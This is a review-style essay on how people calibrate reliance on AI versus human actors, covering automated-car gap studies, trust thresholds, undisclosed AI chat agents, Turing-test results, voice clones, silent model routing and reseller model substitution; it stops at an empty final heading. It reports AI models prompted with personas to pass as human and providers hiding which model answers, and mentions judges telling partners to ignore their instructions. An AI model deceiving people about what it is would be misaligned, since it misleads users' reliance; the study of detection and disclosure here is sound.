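# Misplaced reliance when people cannot tell AI actors from human ones

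## Reliance, calibration and mixed populations

AI systems now drive cars, answer customers and place orders on exchanges, as people also do. Anyone who deals with one has to predict what it will do, often without knowing whether it is an AI. Research on such predictions began with autopilots and factory controllers, whose operators knew they were using a machine. It now extends to roads, shops and markets where the other party could be a person or a program.

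A driver is waiting at the end of a side road. A car is approaching on the main road at 40 km/h, close enough that it will have to slow if the driver pulls out. Either a person or software may be driving the car. The waiting driver has a few seconds to decide whether to go or wait for the next gap.

Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, tested when drivers would merge in front of an approaching car on a quiet road in the Netherlands. Eighteen men sat in their own cars at the roadside and lowered a hand at the last moment at which they would still have merged in front of a Toyota Prius. On some runs the Prius had a fake laser sensor on its roof and a sticker reading "Self-driving", and on those runs the drivers accepted significantly smaller gaps. The same professional driver drove the Prius on every run, keeping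 his hands low on the wheel when it was presented as automated. Nine of the participants later read a note describing the car as cautious and good at predicting other road users, and their mean gap fell from 8.8 to 7.6 seconds. The sample was small and consisted mostly of well-educated men, who signalled when they would merge but did not actually do so. Still, the design isolates the effect of drivers' expectations, because the car's behaviour stayed the same.

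### Trust, reliance and reliability

An actor here means any person or AI system whose behaviour someone else must predict, and its kind is whether it is a human or an AI. Reliance means acting in a way that turns out well only if another actor performs as expected. For example, a driver who pulls out into a tight gap relies on the approaching car to brake. The driver hardly relies on the other car when the gap is fifteen seconds, which may be why kind mattered so little in an early pilot study by TRL, a British transport research body. Most participants decided when to pull out by the size of the gap, and only a few felt more confident pulling out in front of the automated car.

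Trust is the expectation or attitude that leads a person to rely on another actor. Reliability is the probability that the other actor will perform as needed in a given task and setting. A car can be highly reliable on a dry motorway and much less reliable at an unmarked junction in the rain.

How much people rely on something often doesn't match how much they trust it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that supplied one of the field's most cited definitions of trust, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, with an intention in between. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. A driver at the junction may trust the approaching car completely and still wait because there is no hurry, or may not trust it at all and go because the drivers behind have started to hoot.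 In the Dutch test, drivers who reported more trust in the "self-driving" car tended to indicate smaller gaps, but the correlation was only about −0.35, which leaves most of the variation unexplained by trust.

Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, describe cases where people report more or less trust in AI than their behaviour suggests. Some people say they trust an AI system but do not use it. In one cross-cultural study, participants reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, but shifted their own judgements about equally after advice from either. Asking people about their trust is therefore a poor substitute for observing their behaviour.

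Some philosophers object to using the word "trust" for AI systems. They argue that trust involves crediting the other party with goodwill or a sense of obligation, so people can rely on a program, as they rely on a chair, but cannot trust it. Everett and colleagues reply that people treat AI systems as things to trust whether or not the concept strictly applies. Defining trust as an expectation avoids this dispute, and the definition can also be used when nobody has established whether an actor is a human or an AI.

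### When relying pays

How reliable does the approaching car have to be? Suppose that relying on an actor brings a benefit B if the actor performs and a loss L if it fails, both measured against not relying. If the actor's reliability is r, the expected gain from relying is rB − (1 − r)L. This is positive when

r > L / (B + L)

and the fraction on the right is the threshold that reliability has to clear.

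The sociologist James Coleman, in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems* (1981/82), treated trust as a bet. A person should trust if P/(1 − P) is greater than L/G, where P is the chance that the other party proves trustworthy, G is the gain if they do and L is the loss if they don't. This is the same as requiring P to be greater than L/(L + G). Coleman's example was a London banker who had half an hour to decide whether to advance £200,000 to a Norwegian shipowner on the basis of a telephone call. The banker knew exactly how much he could lose and could guess at the future business, but he did not know whether the man would repay. Coleman thought that this probability is often the least known of the three quantities. He also noted that the rule is for someone who neither seeks nor avoids risk; a cautious person will want P to exceed the threshold by some margin.

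Doctors use the rule to decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. With benefit B and harm H, the threshold is 1/(1 + B/H), so a treatment whose benefit is nine times its harm is worth giving once the probability of disease passes 10%. Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014), in *How do physicians decide to treat*, gave written cases to 41 respondents, nearly all practising physicians. As the rule predicts, fewer chose to treat when the ratio of benefit to harm was lower. But a model that also included regret and intuition fitted their answers better than the formula alone, so the threshold works better as a standard for judging decisions than as a description of how people make them.

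How accurate a source must be to be worth consulting depends on the stakes. In an invented example, a customer asks a shop's chat service which branch has an item in stock. A correct answer saves ten minutes and a wrong one wastes five. The service is worth consulting if it is right more than 5/(10 + 5), or one third, of the time, so one that is right half the time qualifies.

At the junction, pulling out saves the driver ten seconds of waiting, but if the other car fails to brake, there is a crash. Suppose the driver would give up ten days of time to avoid the crash, which is a low estimate. Ten days is 864,000 seconds, so the threshold probability of braking is 864,000/864,010, or about 0.99999. Relying on the other car to brake is worthwhile only if it fails to do so less than once in roughly 86,000 such encounters.

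No driver can learn from experience whether a car meets that standard. By a common statistical rule of thumb, n encounters without a failure show, at 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below 3/n. Establishing that the rate is below one in 86,000 would take about 260,000 failure-free encounters, or ten a day for seventy years. When the stakes are high, trust therefore has to rest largely on reputation, regulation, or a belief about what sort of thing is driving, rather than on personal experience. Lee and See make a similar point that people trust engineers they don't know because of the training and rules behind the role.

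### Relying too much and too little

Given this threshold, over-reliance is relying on an actor whose reliability falls short of what the stakes require, and under-reliance is failing to rely on one that meets it. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named the corresponding errors in the use of automation. Misuse is over-reliance by an operator, which can lead to lapses in monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped, and they found that false alarms commonly cause it. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty relied on a malfunctioning navigation system while the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground, and some paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have improved their work. In both cases, people were deciding whether to use their own equipment. The driver at the junction did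 not choose the other car and cannot switch it off, so he or she can avoid relying on it only by waiting.

Behaviour alone does not show which error someone is making, or whether they are making one. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, measured how closely drivers on American roads cut in ahead of other vehicles. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of Waymo's automated cars and 9.57 metres in front of human-driven cars, so drivers relied more on the Waymos. This is over-reliance only if Waymos do not brake dependably enough to justify a gap two metres shorter, and Alhuraish and colleagues allow that some drivers may have correctly learned how smoothly these cars slow down.

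Judging reliance by outcomes is no better. Studies in which an AI advises and a person decides have usually counted following wrong advice as over-reliance. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) show that this leads to contradictions. When a person with AI advice does worse than the AI would have done alone, the natural diagnosis is too little reliance, yet the errors in such studies often come from accepting bad advice, which is counted as too much. The researchers instead define the level of reliance as the probability that the person goes with the AI when the two disagree, and compare it with the level an ideally rational decision-maker would choose given the same information.

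Their framework also splits the loss from bad decisions into two parts. Suppose that five of ten approaching cars would brake and five would not. A driver who pulls out in front of all ten relies on them too often, while one who pulls out in front of five has the right level of reliance but may have picked the wrong five. Guo and colleagues call the loss from picking the wrong cars discrimination loss. A general warning to be more careful could help the first driver but would not help someone who cannot tell which cars will brake.

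### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See had drawn a related distinction about trust, which is an attitude. Calibration is the match between how much a person trusts an actor and how reliable that actor is. Trust that exceeds the actor's reliability is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust.

Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in reliability. Suppose a driver expects every car to brake 95% of the time, but about half the cars brake 90% of the time and the rest 99%. The driver's expectation is wrong for every car but close to the average, so the driver is well calibrated to the traffic as a whole. The driver has no resolution, though, because they expect the same of both kinds of car.

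Specificity is how closely trust matches the particular component and moment. A person with high functional specificity trusts a car's lane-keeping on the motorway without trusting it equally at junctions. A person with high temporal specificity adjusts their trust when conditions change, for instance when fog degrades the sensors, while someone with low temporal specificity relies on the car's long-run record.

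### What the other party may not know

Calibrating reliance is harder in a mixed population, where people meet both humans and AI systems in the same role. Most obviously, people may not know an actor's kind, meaning whether it is a human or an AI. They may also not know its version, meaning which AI system, model or software release is acting, or whether a human is supervising the AI and could step in.

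A driving-simulator experiment by Reddy, Raju and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Behavioral Adaptation of Human Drivers in Predicting Traffic Efficiency*, shows how people can know that a car is automated without knowing which version it is. In one condition, the automated cars looked like all the others, so participants could not see which cars were automated. In the other conditions, the automated cars were yellow. One group met yellow cars with two driving styles in the same traffic, one that followed the car ahead at 1.5 seconds and a more defensive one that kept 3.5 seconds. These participants could see that a car was automated but not which style it used.

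Human supervision is even harder to see. The Dutch Prius was an extreme case, since the supposed AI was a man with his hands out of view. More ordinary arrangements have a safety driver in the seat or a clerk behind a chat program. If the software fails with probability f and the supervisor catches a share c of the failures, the pair fails with probability f(1 − c). This may be far lower than f, but it equals f if the supervisor catches nothing. The Royal Majesty's crew, for example, was aboard throughout and did not notice that the navigation system had failed.

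The importance of knowing which kind of actor one faces depends on the threshold for relying on it and on the reliability gap, the difference in reliability between two kinds or versions of actor in the same task. Suppose human drivers give way 90% of the time and automated cars 99%. If the stakes set the threshold at one third, relying on either is worthwhile. At 99.999%, neither is reliable enough. The right action depends on which kind is approaching only when the threshold lies between the two figures, for example at 95%. A person who cannot tell then has to act on a pooled estimate, a single expectation formed from experience with both, and will be wrong about one of them. A label, meaning any sign or credential that reveals kind or version, would help if it were true, but the sticker on the Prius was false.

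People who do not know whether an actor is a program or a person also lose some of the grounds for trusting it. Lee and See list three grounds: performance (what the actor has done), process (how it works) and purpose (why someone built or employed it). People who do not know what kind of actor they are dealing with can say little about process and must rely mainly on performance. Lee and See note that trust based on a single ground tends to be volatile.

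### Why a transition is hard

The share of AI actors is rising, which changes the average reliability of an unmarked actor even if no individual actor changes. People might slowly learn a fixed mixture, but little is known about how they adjust to a changing one. Reddy and colleagues observed drivers in traffic where half the cars were automated, then applied the resulting models to simulated roads with shares of 25% and 75%. This assumes that drivers treat automated cars the same way whether such cars are rare or the norm.

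The AIs change too. A software update can make a whole fleet of cars more assertive overnight without changing how they look, leaving people with outdated expectations based on the old version.

According to Lee and See, people base their initial trust in something new on past experience of similar situations, including what others have told them. These general expectations matter most when the situation is ambiguous. Carry-over means applying trust or distrust learned from one actor to a different one. Reddy and colleagues planned for carry-over by sending participants along a motorway and a regional road before each set of junctions, because they expected the traffic participants had just met to affect their decisions at the junctions.

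Everyday feedback doesn't correct the errors quickly either. A driver who always waits for automated cars never finds out that they would have braked. A driver who pulls out too readily will usually avoid a collision, and each success looks like proof that the car was reliable enough.

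## Whether people can tell an AI from a person, or one AI from another

People would make fewer of these errors if they could recognise the kind of actor they are dealing with. A customer who knew that a chat assistant was an AI, and which AI, could judge it only by experience with that system. Experiments can measure how well people recognise AIs, but counting the AIs they correctly identify is not enough, because someone who labels every actor an AI will identify all of them.

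### Hit rates, false alarms and d′

Suppose someone chats with a hundred partners and labels each one human or AI. The hit rate is the share of the AIs that they label AI. The false-alarm rate is the share of the humans that they label AI, as when callers mistake call-centre staff for bots. Someone who labels every partner an AI has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 100%, without having distinguished the AIs from the humans.

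Signal detection theory combines the two rates into one measure of sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). It assumes that each partner leaves an impression of being more or less machine-like, and that the impressions left by humans and by AIs form two bell curves of equal width. The judge says "AI" whenever an impression passes some cut-off. The distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations, is

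d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z turns a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve that has that proportion below it. A more suspicious judge uses a lower cut-off, which raises both rates but leaves d′ unchanged. At a d′ of 0 the curves coincide and the judge is guessing. If humans and AIs are equally common and the judge favours neither answer, a d′ of 1 means being right 69% of the time and a d′ of 2 means 84%.

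### AI teammates that nobody announced

In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) put 786 people into groups of three for ten minutes of text chat. Some groups were entirely human, and others included one or two AI agents. Each group ranked survival gear after a winter crash landing, debated whom an autonomous car should spare, or invented a film plot. Everyone had a neutral name such as Kevin or Bob. The agents wrote casually, with occasional slips, and checked the chat roughly every 25 seconds, with a 50% chance of posting each time. The researchers told participants they would be working with other participants and did not mention AI. Afterwards, each participant labelled both teammates as human or AI, giving 1,572 judgements.

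| Teammate | Labelled "AI" | Labelled "human" | "Not sure" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 217 | 358 | 110 | 685 |
| Human | 245 | 495 | 147 | 887 |

The hit rate was 217/685 (0.317) and the false-alarm rate was 245/887 (0.276), which gives a d′ of −0.476 − (−0.593) = 0.117. The 95% confidence interval, from −0.007 to 0.257, includes zero, so the participants may have been guessing. Even at the top of that range, an unbiased judge would be right only about 55% of the time.

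Yan and colleagues compared people by age, education, personality and knowledge of AI, and found no group that did better. But each person made only two judgements, so the data could hardly have revealed a skilled minority. Participants did rate the AIs as slightly less human than the people (5.10 against 5.40 on a seven-point scale) and trusted them slightly less (5.22 against 5.47). An agent's manner made a bigger difference to trust, with agents told to be supportive scoring 5.57 and those told to be contrarian scoring 4.87.

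Participants failed to use plenty of evidence in the conversations. They tended to take quick replies as a sign of AI, although the agents were no quicker than people and, across the whole sample, slightly slower. Conversational language made them less likely to say "AI", but the agents used more of it than people did. The agents also used fewer function words (words like "the" and "of"), a more varied vocabulary and a more positive tone.

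A statistical model that used these features identified the AI in 95% of the groups with two humans and one AI, compared with the third expected from guessing. When given a randomly chosen AI and human, it scored the AI as more likely to be an AI about 98% of the time, and removing all timing information made no difference. The model had some advantage over the participants, because Yan and colleagues trained it on labelled conversations with these agents before testing it on groups it had not seen, whereas the participants had no labelled examples. Agents with different instructions might also show different features.

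*The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration* (Yan, Han and colleagues, 2025) almost certainly describes the same experiment as the 2026 paper, so the two should count as one study. Its 905 participants match the 2026 paper's enrolment, and the tasks, the agents' timing and the scores from a 15-person pilot also match. The earlier paper reports a hit rate of 30.8% and a false-alarm rate of 27.6%. It dates the sessions to August and September 2025, so the agents are now more than a year old. It also reports that people in two-human teams with a contrarian AI felt less safe speaking up than people in all-human teams, even after the researchers allowed for how well each person had spotted the AIs.

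### What a judgement of "AI" is worth

Suppose that 40% of the partners on some chat service are AIs. A user talks to one of them and concludes that it is an AI. If the user is as good at this as Yan and colleagues' participants, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the user is right:

(0.40 × 0.317) / (0.40 × 0.317 + 0.60 × 0.276) = 0.127 / 0.292 ≈ 0.43

The user's judgement of "AI" has raised the probability that the partner is an AI from 40% to 43%. A judgement of "human" would have lowered it to 38%. The changes are small because people said "AI" almost as often about humans (27.6% of the time) as about AIs (31.7%), so a judgement of "AI" multiplies the odds by only 1.15. If only 5% of partners are AIs, a partner whom the user labels "AI" still has about a 94% chance of being human.

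Suppose that the clerks on this service are as reliable as the drivers in the earlier example, 90% for humans and 99% for AIs, and that the stakes again require 95%. Before judging whether the clerk is a human or an AI, a customer should expect a correct answer 93.6% of the time. After deciding that the clerk is an AI, the customer should expect 93.9%, only slightly more than the pooled estimate. That is still too low to rely on, even though a clerk who really is an AI would be well above the threshold.

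### When people know a machine is present

Yan and colleagues' participants had no reason to be suspicious until the final questionnaire, when they could no longer ask their teammates anything. People who know that a machine is present might do better. Jones and Bergen (2026) tested this in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, using the game that Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then decides which is the person. They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers and analysed 1,023 games of up to five minutes.

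Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human, over the real person, in 73% of games when it was prompted to play an introverted young person who uses slang. Meta's LLaMa-3.1 was picked in 56% of games with the same persona. Without the persona, the rates were 36% for GPT-4.5 and 38% for LLaMa-3.1. Judges picked ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, in 23% of games, so they were not choosing at random.

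Judges who are wrong 73% of the time have noticed a real difference between the two partners and drawn the wrong conclusion from it, because guessing would make them wrong only about half the time. Jones and Bergen suggest that judges compare each partner with their own idea of how people and machines behave, and that a machine can fit their idea of a person better than a real person does.

*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) objects that such experiments use a very simple version of the test, in which equalised communication hides weaknesses that a freer conversation would expose. It also argues that elaborate prompts measure a strategy for deceiving people more than an ability to converse. Jones and Bergen addressed part of this criticism with 396 more games of 15 minutes each. GPT-5 won 59% of its games and LLaMa-3.1 won 56%, while ELIZA fell to 17%. The objection about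 prompts matters less for deciding whom to rely on, since anyone who wants an AI to pass as a person can write a prompt or have an AI write one. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, had ChatGPT 5.2 write its own.

Segersven and Henttonen expected the model to fail their test because they ran it in Finnish, which has far less text for models to learn from than English and a wide gap between its formal and spoken forms. Of 36 final judgements, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. These results are consistent with guessing, but the sample is so small that they would also fit judges who are right about two-thirds of the time. When the judges relied on language, most often on how colloquial it was, they were wrong more often than right. They did somewhat better when they asked about personal experience or probed the known limits of language models.

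Informal language misled people in the Finnish games, as it had in the group chats, and the persona that doubled GPT-4.5's success at passing as human used slang. In Jones and Bergen's games, the most accurate judges were those who typed nonsense or tried commands such as telling the partner to ignore its instructions. It is not clear whether these tricks helped or whether better judges happened to use them. Most judges made small talk, as most customers would. Judges who knew a lot about language models were not reliably more accurate.

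These experiments all tested short text conversations between strangers. Jones and Bergen propose tests that last for hours, but no participant in these studies worked with the same partner for weeks or learned afterwards which judgements had been right. The results also do not carry over to machines that people can see. People do not mistake a delivery robot for a human courier, but a car that looks the same whether a person or a computer is driving gives even fewer clues than a chat.

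### Voices

People have done better with speech. For *Human or Machine?* (2026), Li, Gao and colleagues recorded volunteers talking to nine voice systems, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for 20 to 60 seconds at a time. In an online game, 397 people made 2,968 judgements of these and other recordings. They judged the voice systems to be human between 7% and 31% of the time, depending on the system, and real people to be human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. Those figures correspond to a d′ of at least about 1. The content of the systems' speech was close to human standard, but their mechanical rhythm, flat emotion and lack of "ums" and breaths sounded wrong.

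Experience helped here, unlike in the text experiments. The listeners most familiar with AI were right 78.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the least familiar. But the listeners heard recordings, and Li and colleagues had removed those in which a system said it was an AI. They collected the judgements by September 2025, and voice systems have had more than a year to improve since.

Two studies tested synthetic voices reading short clips rather than systems that converse. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, listeners distinguished generic AI voices from human ones with a d′ of 1.30. If a voice had a 40% chance of being AI, an AI verdict from an unbiased judge with that sensitivity would raise the chance to about 66%, compared with 43% for the group chats. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, by Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025),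 participants recognised AI voices as AI only about 60% of the time. This is a hit rate, so d′ can't be calculated from it alone. Participants also mistook a cloned voice for the speaker it copied about 80% of the time, which is a more serious problem for anyone who relies on recognising a colleague or relative on the phone.

### One name, several systems

People who know they are dealing with an AI may still be unable to tell which one from the name on the screen. A company can route requests among several models under one product name, for example by sending risky questions to a weaker model. It can also replace or retrain a model and keep the name, as with software updates to cars. A reseller can advertise one model and serve another. Even an honest provider affects the answers through its settings, such as how much randomness it allows in word choice or what instructions it adds before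 the user's own.

Claude Fable 5 is an example of routing. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic launched it on 9 June 2026, with safeguards against misuse, as the first model for general use in its most capable class, Mythos. Automated classifiers screen every request. If they block one in Anthropic's own apps, for example because it concerns hacking or sensitive biology, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers by default. Anthropic says, in a description quoted by Constellation Research, that users are told of the switch and that the answer is labelled with the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays with Opus until the user switches back.

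Users who wanted help with building advanced AI got no such notice. Anthropic wrote in the system card, the safety document it published with the model, that the safeguards for these requests "will not be visible to the user" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, described this as a silent switch to a less capable model, but according to the card, Fable 5 would still answer, with its effectiveness limited. The name on the screen would then have been accurate, but the answer would have been worse than users expected from that model. A researcher who received a poor answer could not have known whether the model was incapable or had been deliberately limited.

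Anthropic had disclosed the practice in a 319-page document but did not tell the person making the request. After a day of criticism, it apologised and promised that these requests would also visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 or, for software that calls the model directly, return a reason for the refusal.

Even a visible fallback to another model makes it harder for people to judge a model. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, professional testers could not readily tell whether they were getting a Mythos-class model or a lesser one under the same name. In a hypothetical example, if Fable would score 90 on a test and Opus 70, and a quarter of the questions fell back to Opus, the measured score would be 85, which is wrong for both models. Ordinary users form skewed impressions in the same way. Anthropic warns of high fallback rates even for routine cybersecurity work with Fable 5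 and its successor 5.1, so a security engineer and a novelist who pay for the same product will use different mixtures of models.

### Catching a substituted model

Resellers have a simpler motive to obscure which model they are running, because they save money by using a cheaper one. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) formalised the problem and tested existing detection methods. They considered providers who compress the advertised model, swap in another model for only some requests, or recognise well-known test questions and treat them differently.

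Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, investigated whether "shadow APIs" replace the models they advertise with others. (An API lets other software use a model.) These services resell access to leading models, either at a lower price or in countries where the official service is unavailable. The researchers identified 17 of them, which 187 research papers had used, and audited three popular ones. On a test of medical knowledge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of questions correctly through the official service and about 37% through each of the three resellers. Anyone whose trust in the model came from using Google's own service would have relied far too much on the resellers' version.

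Low accuracy could come from a faulty service rather than a swapped model, so Zhang and colleagues compared the style of the answers with known "fingerprints" of different models. Of the 24 connections they checked, 11 failed. They treat a match with another model as evidence, not proof, of what is running, and draw no conclusion about the resellers' intentions. They also warn that a service that passes once may fail later, because the reseller could change models at any time.

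Substitution is harder to catch when it affects only one request in ten, since no single answer then reveals it. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test for this case that uses only the text of the answers. The tester runs a copy of the advertised model and measures how surprising each answer is to it:

score = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

When an honest provider uses unusual settings, the scores of all the answers shift together. The test removes this shift by finding the level of randomness at which the scores balance out around zero. It then counts the answers that still score above 3, and flags the provider if there are more than the real model produces under a range of legitimate settings. Without this allowance, the developer of one of the models would have failed the test, because it applies an unusual setting itself.

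With 200 requests, the test flagged each of 26 honest connections at most 6.9% of the time. Its detection rate at 10% substitution varied widely. For one Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba, it detected one supplier's copy of the previous release 33% of the time from short answers and 69% of the time from longer ones. If one provider in ten cheats this way, a flag means at least a 51% chance of cheating with the short answers and at least a 97% chance with the longer ones, which produced far fewer false alarms. But when the same previous release came from the developer's own platform, the test never detected it from the longer answers at 10% substitution, and detected it only 7% of the time at 25%. Models from other companies were much easier to detect. An unannounced switch to a model's previous release may therefore be the hardest change to detect, even with software.

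The test also requires a copy of the advertised model, and outsiders do not have copies of closed models such as Claude or GPT. Cai and colleagues point to secure hardware that can certify which model is running, but this works only if the provider agrees to install it.

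## What people learn when the kind of actor is hidden

People who cannot tell an AI from a person still find out how each encounter went, such as whether a clerk's answer was right or another car braked. They use these outcomes to learn what to expect. If they cannot sort the outcomes by kind of actor, they form a single expectation for both AIs and people, which is the pooled estimate.

### One estimate for two kinds

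Suppose customers can ask a shop's chat service whether a spare part will fit their boiler. A share p of the clerks are AIs with reliability r_A, and the rest are humans with reliability r_H. After enough questions, customers who cannot tell the clerks apart will expect a right answer with probability

m = p × r_A + (1 − p) × r_H

Subtracting each kind's true reliability gives the error about that kind:

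error about AIs = m − r_A = −(1 − p)(r_A − r_H)

error about humans = m − r_H = p(r_A − r_H)

If the AIs are more reliable, customers underestimate the AIs and overestimate the humans. The two errors always add up to the reliability gap, and the error is larger for the rarer kind. If the gap is 8 percentage points and 10% of clerks are AIs, customers underestimate the AIs by 7.2 points and overestimate the humans by 0.8. If 90% are AIs, these figures swap, even though each clerk is as reliable as before.

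The errors cancel when averaged over all encounters, as they did for the driver who expected every car to brake 95% of the time. A survey comparing customers' average trust with the service's average accuracy would not reveal these errors.

### What pooling costs

Suppose human clerks are right 90% of the time and AIs 98%. A customer who doesn't want to rely on the chat can phone the manufacturer for £1. Acting on a wrong answer costs £19. The benefit B of relying on a right answer is therefore £1 and the loss L from a wrong one is £19, so relying is worthwhile only if the answer is more than 19/20, or 95%, likely to be right. On average, relying on an AI gains 0.98 × £1 − 0.02 × £19 = £0.60, while relying on a human loses £1.00.

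When half the clerks are AIs, the pooled estimate is 0.94, just below the threshold, so customers rely on nobody. They avoid the losses from human clerks but forgo £0.60 with every AI, or 0.30B per encounter on average. When 80% are AIs, the estimate is 0.964, so customers rely on everyone and lose 1.0B on average each time the clerk is human.

| Share of AIs | Pooled estimate | Customers rely on | Average cost per encounter of not knowing the kind |
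|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.916 | nobody | £0.12 |
| 50% | 0.940 | nobody | £0.30 |
| 62.5% | 0.950 | either | £0.375 |
| 80% | 0.964 | everyone | £0.20 |
| 95% | 0.976 | everyone | £0.05 |

The loss from misplaced reliance is largest when the pooled estimate equals the threshold, which here happens at 62.5% AIs. A service that gradually replaces human clerks with AIs must pass this point. At that point, customers who had relied on nobody start to rely on everyone, including the remaining humans, who are no more reliable than before.

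These customers act on an accurate pooled estimate, which is the best they can do if they cannot tell the clerks apart. The last column of the table therefore also shows the most that a truthful label on each clerk could be worth to them.

As with the drivers giving way, pooling does no harm when both kinds of actor fall on the same side of the threshold. With these clerks, that happens when the loss is less than 9 times or more than 49 times the benefit.

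Pooling also weakens the reward for being reliable. If human clerks made up a fifth of the staff and improved from 90% to 92%, the pooled estimate would rise by only 0.4 percentage points. A clerk who became careless would also lose little trust, because customers would spread the blame across the whole staff.

### How fast the estimate moves

So far the customers have had time to learn the true average. A standard model of learning, the Rescorla–Wagner rule, describes how they might get there. After each encounter, a person corrects the estimate by a fixed fraction α of the surprise:

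new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. On average, each encounter removes a fraction α of the error, so (1 − α)ⁿ of it is left after n encounters.

When the share of AIs changes slowly, the estimate stays close to the true average. Suppose the share rises steadily from zero to 100% over 1,000 encounters, and the true average rises from 0.90 to 0.98, or 0.00008 per encounter. The estimate then trails the true average by 0.00008/α, which is 0.0016 if α is 0.05.

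A sudden version change is harder to track. Suppose that all the clerks are now AIs and a software update cuts their reliability overnight from 0.98 to 0.90. With α at 0.05, about half of the 8-point error remains after 14 encounters. The average estimate takes ten encounters to fall below 0.95, and the customer loses an average of £1 in each of those ten.

Those figures are averages over many customers, and an individual customer is less likely to notice a drop in reliability when failures are rare. After the update, 23% of customers would get 14 right answers in a row and come to trust the service more than before. If reliability had instead fallen from 99.9% to 99%, failures would have become ten times as common, yet 87% of customers would see none in their first 14 encounters.

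Reacting more strongly to each failure does not solve this. When 80% of the actors are AIs and α is 0.05, one wrong answer cuts a customer's estimate from 0.964 to 0.916, and it takes 11 right answers in a row to bring it back above the threshold. Such a customer is mostly responding to luck. An α of 0.005 would keep the random swings to about one percentage point, but halving any error in the estimate would then take 138 encounters instead of 14. People who want to detect small differences in reliability have to average over many encounters, which makes them slow to notice changes.

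The rule also works only when customers see outcomes, and those who always phone the manufacturer see none, like the driver who always waits for automated cars. If they stopped asking clerks when half were AIs, their estimate stays at 0.94 even as the share of AIs climbs past 62.5%, and they still don't rely on any clerk. Under-reliance can therefore last indefinitely, whereas over-reliance eventually produces failures that correct it.

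### When an aid gets better or worse

*Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues) tested whether people's expectations follow reliability in this way, using a single machine that participants knew was a machine. Participants judged which of two colours dominated an image while an automated aid made recommendations. Over 300 trials, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for another. With α at 0.05, the learning rule would keep its estimate within about 3 percentage points of the true reliability after an initial adjustment to the trend.

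Trust fell in the group whose aid got worse, but it also fell in the group whose aid improved from 50% to 100%. Trust rose as the aid improved only in a second experiment, where the aid started at 70%. If participants had initially expected much more than 50%, the rule could explain an early drop in trust, but trust should then have recovered.

One possible reason is that nobody told the participants which answers were right. The task was hard, and without feedback a bad recommendation looks much like a good one. Two relevant follow-up experiments at the same laboratory each had 80 participants and used images split 51 to 49 between blue and orange.

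Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, had participants answer, see an aid's recommendation and then answer again, without feedback. The aid became more reliable over the experiment for one group and less reliable for the other. Reported trust stayed flat in both groups, but behaviour changed slightly. When the aid disagreed with them, participants whose aid was improving switched to its answer more often as the experiment went on, and those whose aid was getting worse switched less often. These two trends differed significantly from each other, although neither differed clearly from zero.

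The second study, *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (Holland and Neyedli, 2025), gave participants the right answer after every trial, which is all the learning rule requires. Their trust still did not follow the aid's reliability. Those who started with a perfect aid trusted it more throughout than those who started with a useless one. Participants' accuracy rose and fell with the aid's, and Holland and Neyedli take this as a sign that participants kept relying on it. But that would have happened without any learning, since anyone who follows an aid on a constant share of trials will score better when the aid is better.

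First impressions evidently mattered more than a fixed α allows. Other research suggests two changes to the rule. Yu, Conway and colleagues found that trust changes more slowly as users become familiar with a system, so α should shrink with experience. People would then adapt most slowly to updates to the systems they have used longest. The researchers also found that failures change trust more than successes do. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust* describes the same two patterns in its review of how trust develops.

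Giving extra weight to failures has a large effect in the boiler example. If a failure moves the estimate at twice the rate of a success, a person's estimate of a reliability r settles on average at r/(2 − r), which is always too low. With 80% AIs, the customers' estimate would settle at 0.93 instead of 0.964, so they would rely on nobody. The share of AIs would have to reach about 93%, rather than 62.5%, before they relied on anyone.

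How quickly people learn about a partner may also depend on whether they think it is an AI or a human. In *Who is More Trustworthy, AI or Humans?* (Tan, Li and Wu, 2025), adults repeatedly invested points with a partner. They trusted AI and human partners about equally at the start. Over the following rounds, they invested more with the AI, were more willing to continue after a loss, and learned less from the AI's failures to cooperate. Someone who mistakes a person for an AI might therefore also be slow to learn from that person's failures to cooperate.

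### Choosing among people and undisclosed bots

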